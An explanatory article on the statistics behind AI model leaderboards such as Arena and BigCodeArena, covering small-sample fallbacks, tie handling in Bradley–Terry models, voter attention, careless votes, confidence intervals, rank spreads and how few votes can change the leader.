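The ranking code of BigCodeArena, where people vote on programs written by AI, has several defaults that apply only when the normal calculation can't run. The published copy described here is a pull-request revision (a proposed change), so the live site may work differently.

With fewer than two votes in total, the code gives every model 1,000 points, so the winner and loser of a single vote are tied. With two to nine votes, it runs an unpenalised Bradley–Terry fit but skips the confidence intervals. It stores each margin as zero, which the table shows as a dash. The same dash appears if the interval calculation fails. Readers can't tell these cases apart or know that a dash means the uncertainty is very large rather than small.

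Both thresholds apply to the total number of votes on the board. If the board has 10,000 votes and a new model has one, the code treats the new model like any other. If that one vote was a win, the model's score depends on when the software stops.

Another rule gives every model 1,000 points if all recorded outcomes are the same. The code records each outcome as a win for slot A or slot B, not for a named model. Suppose the board has only five votes, all for the same model. If that model was always in slot A, both it and its opponent get 1,000 points. If it was in slot A three times and slot B twice, the rule does not apply, and the fit can put the two models thousands of points apart.

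If the main fit fails with an error, the code switches to online Elo with K = 4 and a start of 1,000. This also changes the scale, because the main fit multiplies natural log-odds by 400 instead of 174, which makes its gaps 2.3 times too large. A model that is 100 Elo points better than an average of 1,000 would get about 1,230 from the main fit, but about 1,050 from the fallback after 120 votes. The ranking table has no column for the method, so a visitor would see only a lower score and another dash.

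### Minimum votes and extra sampling

Most sites avoid the worst of these problems by hiding results based on few comparisons. TTS Arena requires 100 votes before a model appears, and labels it "Preliminary" until it has 300. Visitors can tick a box to see newer models. *CoArena* (2026) sets the minimum at 30 battles. Until then, it withholds the fitted score, because the penalty would largely determine the score of an agent that had won or lost every battle. It shows a running estimate instead, with an interval spanning the whole scale.

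| Leaderboard | Minimum before a fitted score appears | Smallest 95% margin at that point (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeArena (pull-request code) | 2 votes on the whole board | none meaningful |
| CoArena | 30 battles | 124 |
| TTS Arena | 100 votes | 68 |
| Arena | 1,000 votes, typically more | 22 |

The last column applies the formula above. A minimum makes extreme scores rarer, but it is not enough to rank closely matched models. A model that has just met Arena's minimum has a margin of error three times the 7-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

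Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels, try several variants, and withdraw the ones they don't want. If they later release a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes, even if it received many during testing. The new votes matter because a developer is likely to release the variant that did best in testing, and part of its lead may have been luck. Under an earlier rule, described in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site listed such models after 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, so the votes that had helped a developer choose a variant also counted towards its published score.

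A site can also shorten the cold start by showing new models more often. CoArena gives an agent with n battles a sampling weight of 1/√(n + 4), so a new agent is five times as likely to appear as one with 96 battles. Arena normally draws public models with equal probability but allows adjustments. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example. An undated, apparently newer version keeps the adjustments but drops the example. New models arrive often enough for this to matter. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists additions on each day from 22 to 24 October 2026.

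Arena's reweighting corrects for uneven sampling, but it can't replace votes that a model never received. A rarely sampled model takes longer to reach the minimum number of votes, and its rating keeps a wide confidence interval for longer. In a passage quoted by Willison, the critics behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Arena had shown their open-weight model, Aya Expanse, noticeably less often than proprietary models in 2024. Arena committed to a consistent sampling rate that December, but the critics wrote that they still saw differences afterwards.

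## Ties, undecided votes and votes cast from habit

Every vote in the examples so far has had a winner, but real voters are often undecided. In the three sets of Arena votes that Tang and colleagues replayed, voters called roughly 30% to 40% of contests a draw. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for draws, so the analyst has to decide what a draw means before fitting scores. The formula also assumes that every vote for a winner is evidence of quality, even if the voter skimmed both answers and picked the longer one.

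### How ties pull two models together

Arena's rule, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) write it out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, gives each win or loss a weight of 2 and counts a tie as one win plus one loss. A tie is therefore worth half a win to each side. Suppose A beats B in 60 votes and loses 40. The gap is

400 · log10(60/40) = 70 Elo points

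If the same two models also tie 60 times, the gap becomes

400 · log10((2·60 + 60)/(2·40 + 60)) = 400 · log10(180/140) = 44 Elo points

Ties shrink the gap between two models much as a prior does, since 60 ties have the same effect as 30 extra wins and 30 extra losses. But ties pull the two models' ratings towards each other rather than towards the leaderboard average, and this effect doesn't fade as votes accumulate. With 600 wins, 400 losses and 600 ties, the gap is still 44 points. When the models are fairly evenly matched, ties shrink the gap by roughly their share of the votes, which is 37.5% here.

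When a model has few votes, the way ties are counted can determine whether it has a finite score. A new model with four wins, six ties and no losses against opponents rated zero gets 147 points under Arena's rule. Arena has also suggested dropping ties, which would leave the model with four wins, no losses and an infinite score.

### Counting, dropping or modelling ties

If every pair of models tied equally often, Arena's rule would shrink the gaps between models by about the same proportion without changing their order. The order can change when some models tie more than others. Suppose that against a third model, C, model A has 60 wins, 40 losses and no ties, while model B has 65 wins, 35 losses and 100 ties. B wins more often than A when voters see a difference, but half the voters in B's comparisons saw none.

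Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry formula to give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that voters name a winner only if the difference passes a threshold τ:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB − τ)))

The formula for B is the same with the scores swapped, and ties take up the remaining probability. Davidson (1970) instead made the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie proportional to

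exp(sA), exp(sB) and ν · exp((sA + sB)/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is zero, ties never happen and the ordinary model returns. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls the half-win rule a common heuristic and considers models with explicit ties, such as Davidson's, more natural.

With C at zero, the treatments give these scores in Elo points:

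| Treatment of ties | A (60–40, no ties) | B (65–35, 100 ties) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 70 | 108 | B |
| Half a win each (Arena's rule) | 70 | 53 | A |
| Rao–Kupper, one τ for both pairs | 106 | 53 | A |
| Davidson, one ν for both pairs | 107 | 80 | A |
| Davidson, a separate ν for each pair | 70 | 108 | B |

Davidson's formula appears twice because the result depends on how many tie parameters the analyst allows. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this formula separates whether a vote has a winner from who wins it, while Rao and Kupper's does not. If each pair has its own ν, that parameter absorbs the ties, so they don't affect the scores. If all pairs share one ν, B's 100 ties become evidence that B is close to C, and A's lack of ties becomes evidence that A is far ahead.

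In the fit with a single ν, each model's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties must equal its actual wins plus half its actual ties. Models that face the same opponent are therefore ranked by their average result per vote, with a tie worth one half. A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.575, so A ranks first, as it does under Arena's rule. A tie model can thus change the size of the gaps without changing which model ranks first.

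Which order is more useful depends on the reader. B's 65–35 record should matter more to someone whose questions produce clearly different answers. A typical visitor would often notice no difference between B and C, so for them the ties should count too.

### Draws and easy questions

Except for dropping ties and giving each pair its own parameter, these methods all treat a draw as a sign that two models are close in ability. Tang and colleagues doubted this and tested it by leaving draws out of the rating updates. Their data were 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that handle images. Each rating system still predicted every result, including the draws, and forecast a draw when the two models' chances of winning were close enough.

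Skipping the updates for draws improved average accuracy in all four systems, with relative gains of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for online Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains did not come simply from making fewer updates.

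GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Two competent models will both name the capital of France, for example, and neither answer will be much better. The gap between the models' own ratings mattered much less. Even in the tenth of contests with the widest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

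That nearly flat pattern is weaker evidence against the tie models than it may seem. If equally strong models tie a third of the time, Davidson's formula predicts that models 200 Elo points apart will still tie 30% of the time, only a tenth less often. But when the pattern is this flat, a single draw is very little evidence of how close two models are.

The experiment measured predictions, and the researchers did not report whether any model changed rank. On a large leaderboard, dropping draws may change the order little and mostly widen the gaps between scores, because visitors write their questions without knowing which models will answer, so easy questions should reach all models about equally often. A new model with only ten votes could still get an uneven share of easy questions. If six of the ten are easy and end in draws, Arena's rule will pull the model's score towards its opponents'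 scores, regardless of how it would do on harder questions.

One solution is to let the chance of a tie depend on the question. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model that takes a question and outputs a score for each competing model. In one version, it also outputs a tie parameter, so a tie on an easy question need not count as strong evidence that the competing models are equally good.

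The same work deals with a second kind of undecided vote, "both are bad". In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the leaderboard's forum at Hugging Face, users noted that this button had the same effect on scores as an ordinary tie. Two excellent answers and two useless ones therefore moved the ratings identically. One user suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss to a hypothetical perfect AI. Frick and colleagues did something similar from the other end of the scale by adding an imaginary bad model with a score of zero:

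P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(sA) + exp(sB))

Two models with scores of 0 would get this verdict a third of the time, and two with scores of 2 would get it about 6% of the time. These votes therefore provide evidence of the overall level of the scores, which ordinary votes cannot determine.

### Attention and habit in a single vote

Voters who do pick a winner may not have compared the answers carefully. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the log-odds that a voter prefers one answer to another as

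log-odds = η + β · Δ

Δ is the difference in quality that the voter would see after considering everything relevant. β ≥ 0 measures how much of that difference the voter notices. η is the default, anything that would tip the vote even if the two answers were equally good, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or a liking for bullet points.

The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. β is large when a flaw is easy to spot, but it may be close to zero when finding the flaw means checking a calculation line by line, even if the flaw is serious. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every comparison.

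Suppose 70% of voters prefer A's answer to B's. The log-odds are ln(70/30), or 0.85, and all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | β | Δ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better and voters notice | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| A is far better but voters miss most of it | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good and voters like A's format | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| A is worse but voters like its format even more | 1 | −0.5 | 1.35 |

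An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of 147 Elo points in every row. The last row is especially worrying when the votes are used to train a reward model, because training another model on that reward would push it towards the format and away from the better answer.

Uneven attention can also put the wrong model first, even when nobody votes from habit. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but voters find the difference between B and C much easier to see. A wins 60% of votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C, so a majority picks the better model in every pair. But with 100 votes per pair, A has 120 wins in total and B has 128, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts B ahead by about 21 points. More votes in the same proportions would make that wrong order look more certain.

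### Why more votes or a prior cannot separate them

More votes of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise, but we couldn't use them to determine which row of the table is true, because the probability of the votes depends only on the total, η + β · Δ. Xing proves that for any quality scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed preferences exactly.

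A prior does produce a single answer, but it also determines how the 0.85 is divided between quality and habit. Suppose β is known to be 1, and the analyst gives Δ and η independent normal priors centred at zero. If both priors have a variance of 1, the best estimate assigns half of the 0.85 to quality, which makes A's lead 74 points. An analyst who expects habits to be weaker than quality differences, and sets the variance of η to 0.25, gets 118 points. One who expects the opposite and swaps the variances gets 29.

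Unlike the priors on short records, these priors affect the estimate however many votes are collected. With both variances at 1 and unlimited votes, the estimate of Δ still has a standard deviation of 123 points, and the analyst would still have to allow a 27% chance that A's answer is worse.

A test on the votes can detect influences other than a single quality score. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the example of uneven attention, they add up to 2. Xing started with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and ran this kind of test on the 15,001 votes left after removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. In those votes, 4.2% of the variation was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and differences between users or topics could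 also cause it.

The rule for ties also affected this result. When Xing counted each tie as half a win, the p-value rose to 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The test does not detect a consistent taste. If voters give each model a fixed bonus for its style, the bonuses cancel around every circle of comparisons, and the fit adds each bonus to the model's score. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the scores measure quality alone.

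### Observations that could help

Some habits are easy to separate from voters' opinions of the answers by changing what voters see. Suppose A wins 70% of votes when its answer is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0. Their average, 0.42, comes from the answers themselves. The habit of choosing the left adds 0.42 when A is on the left and subtracts 0.42 when it is on the right. Random placement cancels most of this effect in the total, and Frick and colleagues found minimal left–right bias among Arena's voters anyway. A preference for long answers is harder to remove because it affects votes whichever side the longer answer is on.

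Comparisons with a known difference in quality, Δ, would help more. With several such pairs, researchers can estimate from the votes both how strongly voters respond to Δ and which way they lean when it is zero. Xing illustrates this with an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive one. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one full step of real difference.

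People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about how much better one bar was, while the choices showed little more than which one was better. A site that recorded response times could use them to look for even splits that have some cause other than closely matched options.

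Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, though. A fast vote on a website could mean that one answer was obviously better or that the visitor read neither. Gaze is ambiguous too, since people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it. Researchers would probably need to calibrate response times and eye movements on questions with known answers before using them to correct a leaderboard.

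### Estimating how reliable each voter is

Another approach is to estimate attention for each person instead of each comparison. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, gave every voter k a reliability θk:

P(k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θk · (sA − sB)))

Voters with a high θ usually agree with the overall ranking, those whose θ is zero vote at random, and those with a negative θ tend to vote against the ranking. The method estimates the voters' reliabilities and the models' scores together.

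This means we can't tell from the votes alone which end of the ranking is the top. If we reverse the signs of all the models' scores and all the voters' reliabilities, every probability stays the same. Of five unconstrained runs from random starting points, two gave one order and three gave its reverse. Requiring the reliabilities to add up to 1 settles the direction. This relies on the assumption that most voters are responsible, which is reasonable but isn't derived from the votes.

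The test started with 33,000 Arena conversations from 2023, which came from 13,000 internet addresses. It included only voters with at least 50 votes, to have enough data on each person. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes, so the method did not model the people who cast the other 87%. On a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new model scored 0.758, compared with 0.749 for ordinary Elo.

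In simulations, Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half the voters, for instance by reversing votes or replacing them with random ones. Their method gave nearly all of these voters a negative reliability, and its rankings had about 30% as much inconsistency as those from ordinary Elo.

Real voters are harder to classify. Since θ measures agreement with the overall ranking, a careful specialist with unusual needs could look unreliable. And if higher-ranked models tend to write longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one could look very reliable, because the statistical model has no term for that habit.

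### What careless votes do to ranks

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) measured how much careless voting could change model rankings. Using the same public release of Arena votes as Xing, they replaced a share of the votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st. Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st place.

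Random votes push every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of votes are coin tosses, a 60% win rate becomes 59% on average. That would shrink the gaps between models but mostly keep their order, so the moves in opposite directions were probably due to chance. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, and a small change in score can move a model several places in the crowded middle of the table. It is unknown how many of Arena's real voters are careless.

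Votes that always favour the same model, regardless of quality, are pure default in Xing's terms. Their effect is more predictable. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of votes to one of the three models, its rank improved by at least four places in every case.

Filtering out careless votes is difficult because honest voters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students, with no time limit, to judge answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the others would have removed these careful judges too.

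The researchers argue that such votes are still informative, because they suggest that the models are about equally good at these questions. On Xing's account, voters may also have missed a real difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking people to explain their choices, which could make them read more carefully and give analysts more information for judging each vote. They also suggest comparing the overall model rankings implied by each user's votes, since people who disagree about single answers often agree more about which models are better. This comparison requires many votes from each user, but most visitors to Arena leave only a few.

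## Confidence intervals for scores and ranks

Arena prints a margin after each score, such as 1,527 ± 10, which its help page describes as the confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true score in 95% of repeated samples. The margin covers only random variation in which votes came in, not careless voting, a questionable rule for ties, or a developer's decision to publish only its best variant. With few votes, the procedure also relies on approximations that can fail, so the margin can mislead as much as the score.

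### How the margin depends on the number of votes

Suppose again that a model has w wins in n votes against opponents with a known score of zero. If its chance of winning each vote is P, then w varies around nP with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)). The fitted score is the one whose predicted wins equal w. A small increase in the score raises the predicted wins by nP(1 − P) times as much, so dividing the error in w by nP(1 − P) gives the error in the score:

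standard error of s = √(nP(1 − P)) / (nP(1 − P)) = 1 / √(nP(1 − P))

For evenly matched models, P is 1/2 and the standard error is 2/√n in log-odds, or 347/√n Elo points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, which gives the 681/√n that CoArena uses, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. The margin is ±68 points at 100 votes, ±22 at 1,000 and ±7 at 10,000.

The rule comes close to the published margins in the Arena table that IT之家 reprinted on 30 November 2026:

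| Model | Votes | 681/√n | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,255 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5,611 | 9.1 | 8 |
| Muse Wonder | 17,102 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45,277 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,109 | 2.3 | 3 |

Ties can make a margin narrower than the rule predicts. A tie counts as half a win, which is the expected result between equal models, so it adds no variance. If a share t of the votes are ties, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − t).

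Counting ties narrows the margins of error but does not make the ranking any better at telling models apart. In the version of the table that Arena publishes without ties, the leader's vote count falls from 4,273 to 3,309 and its margin of error grows from 10 points to 13, but its lead over the fifth-placed model also grows, from 22 points to 27. For evenly matched models, dropping ties increases gaps and margins by the same factor, 1/(1 − t), where t is the share of votes that are ties.

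One-sided contests widen the margin of error. On 7 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Arena's web-development ranking with 1,797 ± 24 points after 1,199 votes, according to IT之家. For that many votes, the rule gives ±20 if the models are evenly matched and ±25 for a model that wins 80% of its votes.

All these margins are calculated for a fixed mix of votes, so they don't reflect changes in a score caused by changes in the questions. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. According to its changelog, these extra votes narrow the intervals but bring in longer and harder questions.

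### Bootstrap, sandwich and exact intervals

Until July 2025, Arena calculated its confidence intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then refits the scores. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's refitted scores forms its interval.

Resampling the votes works well when they already include every kind of result that more voting would produce. A record of ten wins and no losses is missing the losses, so every resample is also unbeaten, the refitted scores are all the same, and the interval has zero width. On a leaderboard, that interval would look like the zero margins that BigCodeArena's code stores when it skips the calculation.

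An exact binomial interval instead includes every true win rate reasonably compatible with ten wins in ten votes. A model with a true win rate of 69% has about a 2.5% chance of winning ten in a row, so the interval runs from 69% to 100%. In Elo points, the interval starts at about 140 points above the model's opponents and has no upper limit.

Arena now uses a formula known as the sandwich:

variance = H⁻¹ · M · H⁻¹

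H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, and M measures how far the results scatter around the predictions. For one model against known opponents, H is the sum of P(1 − P) over its votes, and M is the sum of (y − P)² over the same votes, where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and there are no ties, H and M are about equal, and the formula reduces to the standard error above. If the model is wrong, M still reflects the actual scatter.

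For short records against opponents at zero, the three methods disagree widely:

| Method | 9 wins, 1 loss (score 382) | 10 wins, no losses (score infinite) |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, middle 95% | 147 to infinity | no width |
| Sandwich | 23 to 741 | about ±108 around wherever the software stops |
| Exact binomial | 38 to 1,038 | 140 to infinity |

With nine wins and one loss, 35% of resamples leave out the loss, so the upper end of the bootstrap interval is infinite. The lower end is too high. Chiang and colleagues also tried the pivot bootstrap, a variant that mirrors the interval around the original score. For this record, it would give an interval from minus infinity to 616.

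The sandwich interval is always symmetrical, although ten votes are much stronger evidence against low scores than against high ones. The interval is worse for an unbeaten model, because H and M both shrink towards zero as the score rises, while the variance computed from them stays near 1/n. Zermelo's procedure puts this model at 802 ± 109 after 100 rounds and at 1,200 ± 108 after 1,000, so the same ten votes produce two 95% intervals that do not overlap. The failure is easier to see with the plain formula, 1/√(nP(1 − P)), which gives a margin of 1,093 points after 100 rounds.

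Exact intervals are most useful as a check on a newcomer's first votes. They are not a complete replacement because the simple version requires opponents of known and equal strength.

Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich method in 2024 because its intervals were narrower in large samples. In their tests on simulated votes, about 95% of the intervals contained the true score. However, the main simulation drew the true scores from a range of 0 to 1 in log-odds, so no model could be more than 174 Elo points better than another. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the intervals perform when a model wins or loses almost all its comparisons.

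LMArena switched from the bootstrap to the formula in July 2025, when it reported that the two methods gave closely matching intervals on its data. The main gain was speed, because the formula needs only one fit while the bootstrap needs many. LMArena wrote that its Arena-Rank package, which combines the formula with other improvements, runs over 30 times faster than the old code. In the package's sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85. Multiplying the square root of the variance by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.46 on either side of the rating, which produces the printed limits of 1,117.61 and 1,130.53.

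### Why a penalty narrows the interval

A penalty acts like extra votes, so it makes the estimate look more precise. With a normal prior of variance v, the standard error becomes

1 / √(nP(1 − P) + 1/v)

For nine wins and one loss, a prior with v = 1 changes the estimated score from 382 ± 359 to 216 ± 206. The interval is 43% narrower, but its centre moves towards the average.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the model. Suppose a model has a true win rate of 90%, which corresponds to a score of 382, and receives ten votes. Over many repetitions, its penalised score would average about 219. Its "95%" interval would contain 382 only 74% of the time, because with eight wins or fewer the interval ends below 382. With v = 0.25, the interval would never contain 382, even after ten wins.

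Across many models whose true scores follow the prior, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true score. The intervals that miss would mainly be those for exceptional models, which a leaderboard is meant to identify.

Adding a penalty does not fix the bootstrap either. With v = 1, every resample of the 10–0 record gives exactly 284 points, so the interval still has zero width even though the score now looks plausible.

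### How the anchor changes the margins

Setting one model's score to zero (the anchor), instead of making all scores sum to zero, changes the reported margins of error but not the score gap between any two models.

Suppose three models are equally good and each pair has been compared 100 times. If the scores are set to sum to zero, each model's margin is ±32 points. If the first model is the anchor, its margin is zero by definition and the other two have margins of ±56. The margin on the difference between any two models is ±56 in both cases.

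An anchor with few votes makes every other model look more uncertain. In Arena's November table, the leader has a margin of ±10 and the model with 819 votes has ±21. If the model with 819 votes were the anchor, the same votes would give the leader a margin of about ±23, since the two errors combine as √(10² + 21²). An older model's margin would widen from ±3 to ±21.

### What reweighting does to the variance

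Arena's inverse weighting, which makes votes on rarely drawn pairs count for more, also affects the margins. Suppose A has met B 900 times and C 100 times, and all three are equally good. Weighting the two pairs equally makes each vote against C count nine times as much as a vote against B. The precision then depends on

effective votes = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is 360 here, although A has 1,000 votes. Its margin grows from 22 to 36 points.

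If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this would be a pure loss, because the weighted and unweighted fits would estimate the same score. Weighting helps when the model is wrong. Suppose B and C both have a score of zero, but A wins 60% of its votes against B and 50% against C. Without weights, A wins 59% overall and scores 63 points, mostly because the site often paired it with B. With the two pairs weighted equally, A gets 55% and 35 points, however often the site draws each pair.

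When Arena introduced an improved version of this scheme in July 2025, it acknowledged that the intervals became wider and more models tied, especially on boards with fewer votes per model, such as the one for images. This effect may also explain the unexpectedly wide margins of some older models. The model with 194,909 votes has a margin of ±3, which the rule of thumb would give for about 51,500 votes.

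Weighting helps a new model's rare pairs count fully towards its score, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few votes. With full inverse weighting, a pair with one vote would count as much as a pair with 1,000.

### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena turns these intervals into ranks in two ways. The raw rank is a model's position when all models are sorted by score, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow:

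best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Arena's written formula omits the word "other", but the published ranks match only if the model itself is left out of the count. Three models from the November table show how the calculation works:

| Raw rank | Score | Interval | Models entirely above it | Other models that could be above it | Rank spread |
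|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 1,500 to 1,508 | 2 | 9 | 3–10 |
| 7 | 1,502 ± 5 | 1,497 to 1,507 | 2 | 13 | 3–14 |

(The fifth column includes the models in the fourth.)

The same margin of error spans more ranks where models' scores are close together. The leader's margin of ±10 leaves it three possible ranks. A model in 24th place with 3,995 votes has the same margin but could rank anywhere from 9th to 50th. The model with 819 votes could rank anywhere from 225th to 295th.

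Chiang and colleagues' earlier approximate ranking reported only each model's best rank, which favoured models with few votes. In the November table, a model with 132,181 votes scores 1,487 ± 3 and has a best rank of 13. The model in 24th place scores two points less, but its wider interval gives it a best rank of 9, so the earlier ranking would have placed it four ranks above the first model.

Rank spreads also depend on the choice of anchor. Using the 819-vote model as the anchor would widen the margins and stretch the leader's rank spread from 1–3 to about 1–30. All the models would share most of the added uncertainty, so it would cancel in any comparison between them, but the rank spread does not account for this.

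### Overlapping intervals and the test of a difference

Two models can have overlapping intervals and still be clearly different. In the table of 30 November, Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,527 ± 10 and Muse Wonder has 1,512 ± 6. Their intervals overlap between 1,517 and 1,518. But it would be unusual for one score to be far too high and the other far too low at the same time. If the errors are independent, the margin of the difference is

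√(10² + 6²) = 11.7

The gap is 15 points, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. When both models have the same margin m, a gap is significant at this level if it exceeds 1.41m, but the intervals separate only if it exceeds 2m. Requiring separate intervals is therefore too strict, equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level. Comparing the gap with just one model's margin is too lenient.

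The seven-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, is smaller than its margin of error of 11.2 points. Both models would need about 19,000 votes to bring that margin down to seven.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser criterion than overlapping score intervals. The leader's spread of 1–3 and the fifth-placed model's spread of 3–10 both include third place, so the two count as tied, although their score intervals are eight points apart.

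The square-root formula is an approximation because the errors in two scores are not quite independent. In the example with three models, it gives ±45 for the gap instead of the correct ±56. The discrepancy is usually much smaller with hundreds of models, but an exact test needs the covariance between the two scores, which Arena's tables don't include.

### Intervals that hold for all ranks at once

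If each of 427 models has a 95% confidence interval, about 21 of those intervals should miss the true score, so we can't be 95% confident in the whole table. A model's rank depends on the other models' scores as well as its own, so an error in any of them can make the rank wrong.

Chiang and colleagues calculated a single region that has a 95% probability of containing all the true scores at once. They noted that a ranking technically requires such a region but that it is conservative, and they published both the intervals based on it and separate intervals for each model. The region's 95% guarantee covers every possible combination of scores, which is far more than a ranking needs. It makes each margin about four times as wide with 50 models, and with 427 it would widen a margin of ±10 to ±111.

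A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of intervals. For 427 models this roughly doubles each margin.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build confidence sets for ranks from the differences between scores. For each model, they count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. A marginal set contains the true rank of one model chosen in advance with the stated confidence, while a simultaneous set contains the true ranks of all models at once with that confidence.

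Applying Bonferroni corrections to the November table gives these ranges for the leader:

| Method | Leader's possible ranks |
|---|---|
| Separate tests of each difference, no correction | 1–2 |
| Arena's rank spread | 1–3 |
| Tests of the leader against 426 others, corrected | 1–4 |
| Tests of all 90,951 pairs, corrected | 1–8 |
| Overlap of corrected intervals for all 427 scores | 1–10 |

The calculation uses rounded figures and treats errors as independent, so a range could be off by a place or so. Arena's two shortcuts partly cancel, because comparing whole intervals is too strict and ignoring the number of models is too lenient. Its spread is therefore close to the corrected range for a single model, but the shortcuts may not cancel elsewhere in the table. For the leader, 1–8 is the safer range, because the model was not chosen in advance but is in first place because of these same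 votes.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds a confidence set for the τ best, in addition to marginal and simultaneous sets. With τ = 5, the set would list every model that could belong in the top five. A buyer choosing models for further testing could use this list without needing a full ranking.

All of these methods need reliable standard errors. In theory, Bradley–Terry scores can be approximately normal even when most pairs of models have never been compared, provided there are enough comparisons to connect the models well. Much of this theory assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared, which Fang and colleagues consider too restrictive for real networks with clusters and uneven numbers of comparisons. Corrections for multiple testing also rely on the far tails of the normal distribution, where the approximation is weakest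 for models with few comparisons. *Finite- and large-sample inference for ranks using multinomial data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for small samples, with political parties as the example. But voters who pick one party from a list provide a different kind of data from visitors who compare two models.

Adding models to a leaderboard can make its ranks less informative even if every score stays equally precise. Mogstad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked places in the United States by how well children from poorer families did later in life. The 50 most populous commuting zones had fairly narrow ranges of possible ranks, but the rankings became much less informative when they covered all commuting zones, or counties or census tracts instead.

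## How few votes can decide who comes first

A confidence interval does not show whether a model's first place depends on two or three particular votes, or how much luck raised its score if the developer tried twenty versions and published only the highest-scoring one. Researchers have studied the first problem by removing votes from real data and refitting the scores, and the second by simulating such trials and by entering the same model twice.

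### Removing the most influential votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the model in first place. Nobody can check every possible set, because 57,477 votes already contain 1.65 billion different pairs. The researchers used a shortcut instead:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and choose two models to compare, starting with the leader and its closest rival.
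2. Estimate how much the gap between the two would change without each vote.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the model exactly and see whether the order has changed.

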